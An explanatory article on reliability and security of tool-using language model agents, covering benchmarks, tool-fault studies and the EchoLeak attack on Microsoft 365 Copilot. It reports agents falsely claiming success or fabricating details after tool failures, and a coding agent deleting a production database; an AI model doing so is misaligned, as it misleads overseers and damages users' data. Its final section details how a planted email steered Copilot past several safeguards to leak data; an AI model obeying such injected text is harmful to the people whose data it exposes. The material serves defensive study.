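# Reliability and security of language model systems that use tools, run code, train on generated data and combine several models

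## What gets added to a language model, and why each addition can fail

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. By itself, it can write about looking up a fact, running a calculation or sending a message, but it cannot do any of these things. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI's launch post for its chatbot's first add-ons, says that all a model can do out of the box is "emit text", and that another process is needed to act on any instructions in that text.

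Since about 2021 developers have connected language models to outside tools and given them computers to run programs on. They have also trained models on text that other models wrote, linked several models so that one works on another's output, and used models to grade or attack other models. These additions let a text generator book a flight, repair software or move money, but they also create new ways to fail. A system that holds a database password can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it.

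Such a system is usually called an agent. Ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, runs a language model in a loop. The model picks an action, the harness carries it out, and the model reads the result. These steps repeat until the task ends. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, October 2026) expresses this as an equation, in which an agent is a language model plus a harness.

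### A short history of the five additions

The experiments below used models that are long out of date, so their scores are no guide to how current systems perform, but the designs are still in use.

Tools were the first addition. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the current page and had to reply with one command from a short list: search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage, or stop and answer. Any other text counted as an invalid action. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred the best version's answers to those written by people using the same browser.

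WebGPT needed thousands of recorded human browsing sessions for training, but Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed in *ReAct* that a few worked examples in the prompt could be enough. Each example alternated between a written thought, an action and an observation, and the model continued the pattern. The method became popular, though why it works is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains to how closely the worked examples resembled the test problem, and reports that changes as trivial as swapping in synonyms could disrupt the results.

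Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to learn when a tool is worth using. They had the model insert candidate tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and measured how well it then predicted the words that followed. L⁺ is the prediction error when the model sees the call and its result, and L⁻ is the lower of the errors when it sees no call and when it sees the call without its result. They kept only the calls for which L⁻ − L⁺ exceeded a set threshold, and trained the model on those.

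Products soon followed, with ChatGPT plugins in March 2023 and a general "function calling" feature for developers that June. In November 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. By February 2026 it had become the dominant standard. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 tools on public MCP servers. Over sixteen months, the share of downloads that were for tools that change something, as opposed to reading or analysing it, rose from 27% to 65%. Stein could not see whether agents called the tools after they were downloaded.

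Code execution helps with arithmetic, which language models of the early 2020s could often set up correctly but then get wrong. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model write a short program and used a Python interpreter to run it. On a standard set of school word problems, this method scored 72.0%, compared with 65.6% for the same model reasoning in prose. The gap grew much wider when they replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Prose reasoning fell to 23.1%, while the program-writing version still solved 61.2%. OpenAI added the idea to ChatGPT as Code Interpreter in 2023. Stein's figures give a rough idea of how far coding agents have spread since. Software work accounts for 90% of MCP server downloads, and 62% of the new servers in February 2026 showed signs of being written with AI help, up from 6% in January 2025.

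Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model wrote, began as a way to avoid the cost of human writers. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks written by people, prompted GPT-3 to invent similar ones, filtered out near-duplicates and obvious failures, and ended with about 52,000 instructions. Training GPT-3 on this data raised its score on a benchmark of following instructions from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 scored by a version that OpenAI had trained using human annotations. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples by hand, only 54% were valid in every field. Wang and colleagues thought the faulty examples still helped, because most were partly right or at least in the right format.

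By 2026, training on synthetic data was common enough for van Duijn and colleagues to give it a textbook chapter, with sections on its risks. Most companies that deploy agents do not do this training themselves. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had working agents, 14 of which used an off-the-shelf model with no further training. Any effect synthetic data had on those 14 teams' agents came from training done before the teams adopted the model.

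Chains of models also go back to 2021, when *AI Chains*, by Wu, Terry and Cai, split a job into steps and fed the output of each into the next. To make blunt feedback on a talk kinder, for example, one step listed the problems, another suggested a remedy for each, and the last wrote a friendly paragraph. In a study with 20 participants, the chained version gave better results about 82% of the time, with both versions using the same model. Wu and colleagues noted that the design had to handle cascading errors, where a mistake in one step spoils later ones. In the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 59% of deployed systems combined several models, though only 22 respondents answered that question. The reasons are often practical, such as giving easy subtasks to a cheaper model or keeping an old model running because the new one broke the team's workflow.

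WebGPT is an early example of using one model to evaluate another. Nakano and colleagues trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, had the first produce 64 answers to each question, and kept the one the second model scored highest. People preferred the result to a single unselected answer 68% of the time. The researchers warned that over-optimising for such a score can raise it without improving the answers. A language model used to evaluate answers is now called a model judge, and 52% of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey used one (31 responses). Every team they interviewed that used a judge also had people review some of its verdicts. Researchers also use models as attackers, to search automatically for inputs that make another model misbehave.

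### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent about the weather in Boston, an example from OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). Before the model runs, the harness assembles the context window, which is all the text the model can read at one time. It contains the developer's instructions, the user's question and a list of the available tools, with each tool's name, description and a specification of the arguments it takes.

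The model reads this and generates a tool call, a structured request that names a weather function and fills in "Boston" and a temperature unit. The request is only text, so it has no outside effect yet. The harness parses it, perhaps checks it against some rules, and executes the function with whatever passwords and permissions the developer has supplied. When the weather service replies, the harness adds the reply to the context window as text and runs the model again. The model then either answers the user or generates another call. In *OpenAI*, a blog note from the day of the announcement, Willison recognised this as effectively the ReAct pattern, with the developer's own code executing the calls.

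The harness also determines when the model stops. WebGPT's browser allowed at most 100 actions. Schick and colleagues limited Toolformer to one tool call per input because it might otherwise keep calling tools forever and never answer.

After one turn of the loop, the context window contains the developer's rules, the user's request and text from an outside party. The model receives all of it as text, without the separation between commands and data that conventional software can enforce. Developers can label the source of each passage and train models to take the labels into account, which makes confusion less likely, but the model still has to infer from the text which instructions to follow.

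Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read while working, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. For example, an agent summarising an inbox might open a message that instructs it to forward the other messages elsewhere. OpenAI's testers found ways to inject prompts through plugins before the March 2023 launch, and OpenAI warned in its function-calling announcement that untrusted data in a tool's output could redirect the model. A 2026 survey by Jing, Hu and colleagues, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, still describes tool output being mistaken for trusted instructions as the basic failure in how agents use tools. They find the same loss of separation in user input, messages between agents, and tool descriptions, which the model reads before it calls any tool.

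### Failures with and without an adversary

Reliability concerns failures that nobody intends, while security concerns failures that someone deliberately causes. Pan and colleagues use the IEEE's definition of reliability, which is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. If an agent emails a contract to the wrong person, that is a reliability failure if it happened because two clients share a surname, and a security failure if it happened because a web page contained hidden instructions. The client may be unable to tell which occurred.

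The distinction matters most for testing. A developer can estimate reliability by running many typical tasks and counting the errors. If an agent mishandles one ordinary email in ten thousand, that may well be acceptable. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can send it every time, so the error rate on typical messages is a poor guide to how the agent will handle an attack. The "specified environment" in the IEEE definition has changed, because the attacker now chooses it.

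Three protections come up again and again, and they date from long before language models.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what executed code can read, change or contact. OpenAI's Code Interpreter ran the model's programs behind a firewall, without internet access. The company acknowledged that this made the feature less useful and accepted the tradeoff.

Least privilege means giving a component only the access that its present task needs. WebGPT could only send search queries and follow existing links. Nakano and colleagues rated the risk from its live web access as very low because of this restriction. A model with access to web forms could, for instance, have edited Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer. The ChatGPT browsing plugin was similarly restricted to fetching pages, which OpenAI said reduced some risks without eliminating them. Any such design can still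 leak data, because a page's address can contain data and requesting the page sends that address to whoever runs the site.

A deterministic check is a rule or program outside the model that always gives the same verdict on the same input, such as a rule that blocks any email to an address outside the company. Persuasive wording has no effect on it. But such checks are crude, and this one cannot distinguish a legitimate outside email from a leak. That is probably why fewer of the systems Pan and colleagues surveyed used deterministic checks (42%) than model judges (52%). Their interviewees said work in customer support or compliance required judgement that simple rules could not capture. The same teams put quality ahead of security, and got much of their security as a by-product of design choices such as letting an agent read but not write.

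### The arithmetic of chains

Most agent tasks take several steps, so a small error rate at each step can become a large one for the whole task. If a task requires n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. That is about 0.61 for fifty steps with p = 0.99, and about 0.36 for twenty steps with p = 0.95. To finish a fifty-step task 90% of the time, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time. The same formula applies to repeated attempts at one task, where researchers write pass^k for the chance of succeeding in all k tries.

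The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster, so it can underestimate how often an agent succeeds. For example, an agent might average 95% success per step because half its tasks are easy (no errors) and half are hard (90% success per step). Over twenty steps, it would complete every easy task and about 12% of the hard ones, or 56% overall, whereas the formula gives 36%.

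Clustered errors are a problem when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each miss one error in ten will both miss one in a hundred. If the reviewers are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, they may both miss nearly one in ten. Stein notes that many agents across the market run on the same few models, so a fault in a popular model reaches every agent built on it.

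The formula also applies only if the first error is fatal, but an agent may notice the error and try again. If the harness detects 80% of failed steps and allows one retry, which also succeeds 95% of the time, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.988. This modest amount of error detection raises the probability of completing the twenty-step task from 0.36 to about 0.79, more than a fairly large improvement in the model would.

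That calculation is optimistic, however, because it assumes that each retry is independent of earlier attempts, which is often untrue. In some of the failed ReAct runs that Yao and colleagues examined by hand, the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. Another 23% of the failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover.

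Practitioners seem to have reached a similar conclusion from experience. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. If each step has a 95% chance of success, a ten-step run succeeds 60% of the time and a five-step run 77%, so a person who checks the work at those points catches many errors before they compound. The survey is from 2025, and agents may now run longer between checks. Frequent review also depends on the error being visible and the damage reversible. When a tool returns a wrong number in the right format, the reviewer has little reason to suspect an error. A retry cannot restore a database that the agent has deleted, which Stein reports has happened in production.

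## Tool-calling agents under repeated runs and broken tools

Developers usually score an agent by running it once on each task, with every tool working, and reporting the share it completes. This score doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same task again, or what it would do if a tool were down or returned a wrong number. Two studies investigated these questions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on every task, then reworded the requests, changed the tools' formats and made some calls fail. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, broke one tool call per run and recorded whether the agent noticed.

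Rabanser and colleagues found that most models lost very little accuracy when tools failed, while Kraishan's agents overlooked four in ten faults of one type. The studies injected different faults and counted different outcomes as coping, which explains most of the apparent conflict.

### An airline desk with a simulated customer

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench ("tau-bench"). The 165 questions from GAIA require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and each has a short answer that a program can match exactly. τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service. The agent gets a policy document and tools for looking up and changing records in a company's database. It then talks over several turns with a second language model playing a customer, who might want to change to an earlier flight. Grading doesn't depend on how helpful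 the agent sounded. A program compares the final database with what it would contain if the agent had done everything right, and the agent passes only if the two match.

The method works only if the target state is correct, and it was wrong for much of the airline set. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited the benchmark in *SABER* and found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks. In the retail tasks they found instructions such as "pay with the credit card" for a customer who had several. They estimated that these errors capped scores at roughly 70% for airline tasks and about 92% for retail tasks. Rabanser and colleagues judged 24 of the 50 airline tasks faulty and kept only the other 26. According to Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of their study's online dashboard, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbade it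 to cancel, and some tasks asked for actions on dates that had already passed.

Removing the faulty tasks raises the highest accuracy on the dashboard from 58.8% for all 50 tasks, reported in Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, to 83.1% for the 26 sound ones. The models also appear better at judging their own work, because an agent that solves a task and is confident in its answer is no longer marked wrong by a faulty answer key. Published τ-bench scores are hard to interpret without knowing which tasks they cover. Stanford figures reported in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* give a range from 62.9% to 70.2% for three models: GPT-5.2, Qwen3.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. If those are airline scores on the original tasks, the models were already close to the highest achievable score.

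The benchmark was followed by τ²-bench in 2025 and a corrected τ³-bench in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Comparing databases can still be a problem even when the answer keys are correct. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution changes nothing in the database, which can happen when the agent should refuse a request. On those tasks, an agent that does nothing ends with the same database as one that handles the customer properly.

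### What repeated runs measure

Suppose an agent solves a given task with probability p each time it tries. Its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its chance of succeeding in all k is p^k. Pass@k and pass^k are, respectively, the averages of these probabilities over all tasks in a benchmark. A programmer who can test five drafts of a function and keep one that works cares about pass@5. An airline cares much more about pass^k, because each customer gets only one run and doesn't benefit if the agent would have issued their refund on another try.

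The true success rate p is unknown, so researchers estimate p^k from recorded runs. If the agent solved a task in c of n runs, the estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With five runs and k = 5, a task counts only if the agent solved it every time. When Yao and colleagues introduced this measure, pass^k, in 2024, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks on an average run, and its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%.

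Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in consistency. Suppose agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B solves every task 80% of the time. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but A's pass^5 is 0.80 and B's is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. B scores higher on pass@5 because it almost always succeeds at least once in five tries, while A still scores 0.80.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the same difference with outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The score is 1 when an agent always gets the same result on each task and 0 when it succeeds half the time on every task. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. Estimating p from only five runs tends to make an agent look more consistent than it is, because an agent with an 80% success rate on a task will succeed in all five runs about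 a third of the time. With five runs per task, agent B's measured score would average about 0.49.

A company would much rather use agent A, because it can find out which requests A fails on and send those to staff, whereas any of B's conversations might go wrong. But a high consistency score doesn't by itself show that an agent works well, because an agent that fails every time also gets one. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 20.0% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.72, and another with 71.5% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.70.

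Those two figures probably come from an earlier formula. Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in the calculation as first published, and the older dashboard figures seem to count only the tasks on which all five runs agreed. If so, we can roughly estimate where real agents lie between A and B. The agent with 83.1% accuracy on the 26 airline tasks would have got five identical results on 20 of them. To reach that accuracy, it must have solved between 17 and 20 tasks every time, so its pass^5 would be between 0.65 and 0.77. An agent like B with the same accuracy would have a pass^5 of only 0.40, so this agent is a good deal closer to A.

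Different models also tend to fail on the same cases. In *Taxi* (2026), four agents each judged whether 2,737 warnings from a code security scanner were genuine. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been independent. One code repository accounted for around half of the shared errors, but without it all four were still wrong on 309 warnings, compared with an expected 65.

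### Fifteen models on twelve measures

In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They scored the models on twelve measures, grouped into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

Consistency measures how similar repeated runs were in their results, the agent's actions and their order, and cost. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero for models that supported this. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers.

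Robustness is the share of an agent's normal accuracy that it keeps when something changes. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each request five ways, as a hurried user might, with typos and abbreviations. They also changed the tools' formats, for example from "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and from 14:00 to 2:00 PM, and injected faults into 20% of tool calls.

For predictability, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing each task. Calibration measures whether an agent is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether it is more confident about the tasks it solved than the ones it failed. An agent that solves 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its ratings don't help a user decide which answers to check.

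The last dimension, safety, combines how often an agent broke a rule with how serious the breach was. On τ-bench, the rules included refunding the right amount and verifying a customer's identity. A model judge read the transcripts and rated the severity. The researchers kept safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

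Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but overall reliability rose slowly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which may be harmless in itself but makes their work harder to audit.

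Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats. Rewording caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where several models lost a good deal of accuracy when the same request was written in sloppier English. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive. Their explanation is that τ-bench allows only a narrow set of valid actions, so a slight misreading does little harm there. On GAIA, it can lead the agent to start with a different web search, and the error grows from there.

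Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Even on τ-bench, it was no better than chance for most models, so a company could not rely on their confidence to decide which cases a person should review. Rule-breaking fell, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common breach in every model.

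These results come from two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and each benchmark was run with a single harness. A different harness might have produced a different profile, and stronger models have come out since May 2026.

### Whether capability will make reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues agree that these problems would disappear at 100% accuracy, since a model that solves every task is automatically consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence. But they argue that models are well short of that on realistic tasks and will probably remain so, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. In the meantime, two models with equal accuracy can differ as much as agents A and B.

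A model's average accuracy limits how inconsistent it can be. If that accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)² and its pass^5 is at least a⁵. At 80% accuracy these minimums are 0.36 and 0.33, which guarantee very little. At 95% they are 0.81 and 0.77, and both reach 0.95 only at 99%. High enough accuracy therefore guarantees consistency, but the best result on the 26 airline tasks was 83.1%. The guarantee also covers only the exact tasks in the test. A model could solve 99% of them as written and still fail when a customer phrases the request differently.

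The objection applies more strongly to the study's overall score. A third of that score measures predictability, calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Many of the agents were overconfident, and the dashboard shows predictability scores close to accuracy. For example, one agent with 50.0% accuracy scored 0.51, and another with 65.4% scored 0.61. The overall score therefore partly measures accuracy. This makes its slow rise more striking, since better accuracy alone would have produced some of the increase.

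Rabanser and colleagues also argue that tests like theirs could have revealed the risk of public failures, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database. They base this on matching each incident to a measure after it happened, and did not test the systems involved.

### Faults with and without an error message

An agent can choose the right tool and arguments and still get a bad result because the tool itself is wrong. Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026), in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, tested how much the tools matter by giving the same agents two toolboxes. GPT-5-mini averaged 73.5% across a range of benchmarks without tools. An agent built on it averaged 71.1% with the older toolbox and 75.8% with the newer one. The newer toolbox had 42 tools and the older one 13, so the gain reflects wider coverage as well as better quality.

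Kraishan studied what happens when a tool breaks partway through a task. He took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that runs its file systems, travel bookings and trading accounts as small Python programs on the researcher's machine. This let him place a layer between the agent and its tools that broke one call per run and left later calls alone. He tested six models in three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3.

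Three of the four faults produced an error message. The tool timed out, was no longer available, or rejected an argument as if someone had renamed the parameter. The fourth was a silent failure, in which the tool returned a wrong result in the expected format with no error message, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Another model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then read the call, the result and the agent's next words and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

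| Fault | What the agent received | Treated as a problem | Same final state as a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct result | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | Error message | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | Error message | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | Error message | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | Normal-looking result | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Overall, agents noticed 91.3% of the faults that came with an error message and 58.8% of the wrong values. These rates are probably too high, especially for wrong values, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free runs where the call had succeeded, so some reports probably coincided with a fault by chance. If agents would have reported problems at that rate anyway, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values and about 88% of the explicit errors.

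The three explicit faults require different responses (wait and retry, find another tool, rewrite the call), yet agents detected them at almost the same rate. Kraishan concludes that agents respond much more to the error message than to the content of a result. To catch a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with other information, such as the capacity of a fuel tank or the length of a list it has just read.

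For the right-hand column, Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in exactly the same state as a clean run by the same model. But two clean runs of the same model and task matched only 63.3% of the time, ranging from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning to 41.7% for three of the other models. A 60% recovery rate therefore may not mean that the fault did serious damage. Compared with the match rate for clean runs, only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

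In this experiment, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, noticed faults less often than their ordinary counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points. They changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, and recovered about equally often. Qwen3 accounts for much of the gap in noticing. The difference for DeepSeek was small enough to be chance, and the one for Claude disappeared in one of the two statistical models. The scoring may also be unfair to reasoning models, since an agent that spotted a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it.

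Telling the agent to check its tool results did not help either. Kraishan reran the Claude pair with a prompt telling the agent to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. In earlier experiments that he cites, a short warning did help models catch a faulty calculator, but those models had only one output to judge and no task to continue.

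The study is small, with 24 tasks run twice per condition. Its models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well outperform them. Faults meant for a particular tool took effect only if the agent called that tool, so the analysis excludes 226 of the 1,920 trials. One person checked the model judge by hand and agreed with it on 85.9% of the 92 trials both had scored. The 95% interval for noticing a wrong value is wide, from 45.7% to 71.2%, but still well below the interval for explicit errors.

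### Why the two studies differ on broken tools

Nearly all the faults in the Princeton study were the kind that agents notice. According to the published procedure, 90% were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures. The rest were truncated, malformed or empty responses, and none of the faults was a plausible but wrong value.

The injected failures were also rarer than the 20% rate suggests. When the published injection code selects a call to fail, it first makes up to three attempts to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so about 2% of calls reach the agent as failures. In a task with ten calls, the agent would meet at least one failure about 19% of the time. An agent that gave up at every failure would still keep roughly 81% of its normal accuracy. Scores on Princeton University's dashboard run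 from 0.81 to 1.00, but agents had to handle few failures to earn them.

The studies also measured different things. Rabanser and colleagues compared accuracy with and without faults and did not test whether the agent noticed them. Dividing Kraishan's recovery rates by the 63.3% for clean runs gives about 0.94 for timeouts and renamed parameters, and 0.95 for wrong values. Only the missing tool, at 0.63, is well below 1. By this measure, the two studies mostly agree.

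The high figure for wrong values is less reassuring than it looks because Kraishan corrupted only what the tool returned and left the underlying records correct. If a customer asks for a balance and the agent reports one that is 40% too high, a test that checks the final database will still pass the run, because the database is correct.

Neither study shows how often tools return wrong values in ordinary use. The logs behind *Taxi*, which cover 10,515 runs without injected faults, suggest which failures arise naturally. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51% of failures were searches that found nothing. For two Gemini models, most were files over the size limit or paths that didn't exist. An empty search is hard to assign to either kind of fault, because it may mean that the thing isn't there or that the agent searched for it badly. The analysis found failures by matching patterns in the tools' replies,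 a method that can't detect a plausible wrong number, so silent failures could be common in such logs and go uncounted.

Kraishan recommends checking values as they enter the agent's context window. Ordinary software can do some of this, such as rejecting a fuel level that exceeds the tank's capacity, but it will not catch a price that is wrong by a believable amount.

Another precaution is to have the agent ask for confirmation before it changes a record. Cuadron and colleagues compared failed and successful τ-bench runs, separating calls that alter records from calls that only read them. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing call that altered a record cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing read cut them by 19%. Some of this difference arises because the test grades the final state of the records, but the calls that alter records are also the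 ones that cancel flights or issue refunds. The researchers had the agent ask the simulated customer to confirm each of these calls, which interrupted about one turn in six. They also added reminders of the policy and trimmed old material from the context. Together, these changes raised a Qwen3 model's airline score by 28% relative to its starting point, and Claude's by 9%. Confirmation would do little about silent failures, however, because the customer usually cannot tell that the agent has read a wrong value.

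### Agents that report results they never saw

An agent can mislead the user about what happened even after receiving a clear error message. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failure-Transparent Agents* by writing 100 short tasks in which a tool had already failed: a web page timed out, an attachment was missing, a test program crashed, the system denied access, or the data was out of date. The model was given the user's request and the failure, and only had to write a reply. Human scorers marked a false success if the reply claimed that something had worked when it hadn't, and a fabricated detail if it contained specifics the model had no basis for.

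Across six models given ordinary instructions, 22.8% of replies contained a false claim of success and 28.3% contained a fabricated detail. Newer and larger models were not safer. False claims of success appeared in 34.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.0% from GPT-5.6 Terra, compared with 6.0% from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

These averages depend heavily on how the users in the tasks behaved. Zhu and colleagues divided the tasks equally among five kinds of request. In the first three models they tested, false success was near zero when the request was neutral, urgent or hinted at an expected answer. It reached 85.0% when the request forced a choice that the missing evidence could not support, and it was also high when the user pressed the model to conceal the failure. The forced choices contribute 17 of the 28.5 percentage points in those models' average. A user who asks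 a plain question about a failed test run will probably get an honest reply, at least from these models. The risk is greater in a workflow that accepts only "pass" or "fail", since it forces a choice every time.

Instructions helped much more here than in Kraishan's experiment. Telling the models not to claim anything they had not observed cut false success from 22.8% to 9.3%. Requiring a reply with four labelled parts (status, evidence, limitation and next action) cut it to 0.8% and raised the share of replies that the scorers judged useful from 74.9% to 98.8%. The difference between the experiments makes sense, because these models could already see the error and only had to report it. An agent that believes a wrong value would presumably give that value as its evidence, so requiring evidence would not help it.

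A tool had failed in all 100 tasks, so a model that always reported failure would also have scored well. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the four-part reply makes models deny real successes. They also do not report that a second scorer checked the first scorer's work.

False reports seem to be rarer in ordinary coding work, where users seldom ask an agent to hide a failure. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) covers 150 sessions in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repaired software. In 2.7% of them, the agent went on to draw conclusions or claim success after a visible tool error, and in 4.0% its report played down or omitted errors that appeared in the logs. In one session (0.7%), it claimed to have changed code or passed tests without making the tool calls needed to do so. These percentages include sessions in which no tool failed, so the rate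 after an actual failure would be higher. Because the harness records every call, a simple program could catch that last kind of false claim by checking whether the tests had run.

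## An email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

An attacker can deliberately mislead an agent in the way a faulty tool does by accident. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that they could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's confidential data by emailing one of its employees. Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The employee did not have to click a link or even open the email. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak. It became public on June 11, 2025, as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

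### How the data got out

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it first searches that person's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* by Ravia (2025), who heads the group that found the flaw. The software then puts relevant passages into the context window, and the model writes its answer from them. Outsiders cannot put questions to Copilot, but the search covered any emails they sent to the employee.

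The attacker's email could therefore sit in the mailbox until the employee asked about a related subject. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the model followed the email's instructions. It picked out sensitive details from the context and wrote them into the web address of an image in its answer. A browser fetches images as soon as it displays a page, so the request for the image sent the data outside the company before the employee clicked anything.

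People usually call this a "zero-click" attack, which slightly overstates how little the victim has to do. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the incident, assume that the victim at least occasionally asks Copilot something. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, interviewed by Goldman (2025) for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described Copilot as scanning email in the background. But in Ravia's more technical account, the email enters the context only when a question causes Copilot to retrieve it.

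Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and all of them failed. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions but did not flag the email. Ravia says such classifiers are hard to train because an injection can be about any topic in any wording, and good examples of real ones are scarce. A second filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers but missed some. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, most of them Microsoft's own, but one approved Microsoft service fetched content from other sites on request, so it passed the data on. Copilot normally cites the documents it has used, which might have alerted the employee, but the email could also suppress these citations.

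These safeguards checked for suspicious text or addresses. None separated the outsider's email from the company's files once both were in the context window. Ravia calls the result a "scope violation", meaning text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few permissions that gets a more privileged program to open files for it.

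GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives two severity scores. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US standards agency NIST rated it 7.5 (high). Both judged that the attack was easy, worked remotely, and required neither an account nor any action by the user. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft, unlike NIST, judged that the damage spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could also alter data.

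Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company could fix the flaw without customers installing anything, but the full fix still took about five months and went out in May. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May, and that it took time to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and images from outside content, and that customers can keep outside communications out of its context in some situations.

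There is no sign that anyone used EchoLeak against a real target. Microsoft's advisory said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none" in the database entry. These statements probably rely largely on what Microsoft could see on its own servers, since a victim would have noticed at most a broken image.

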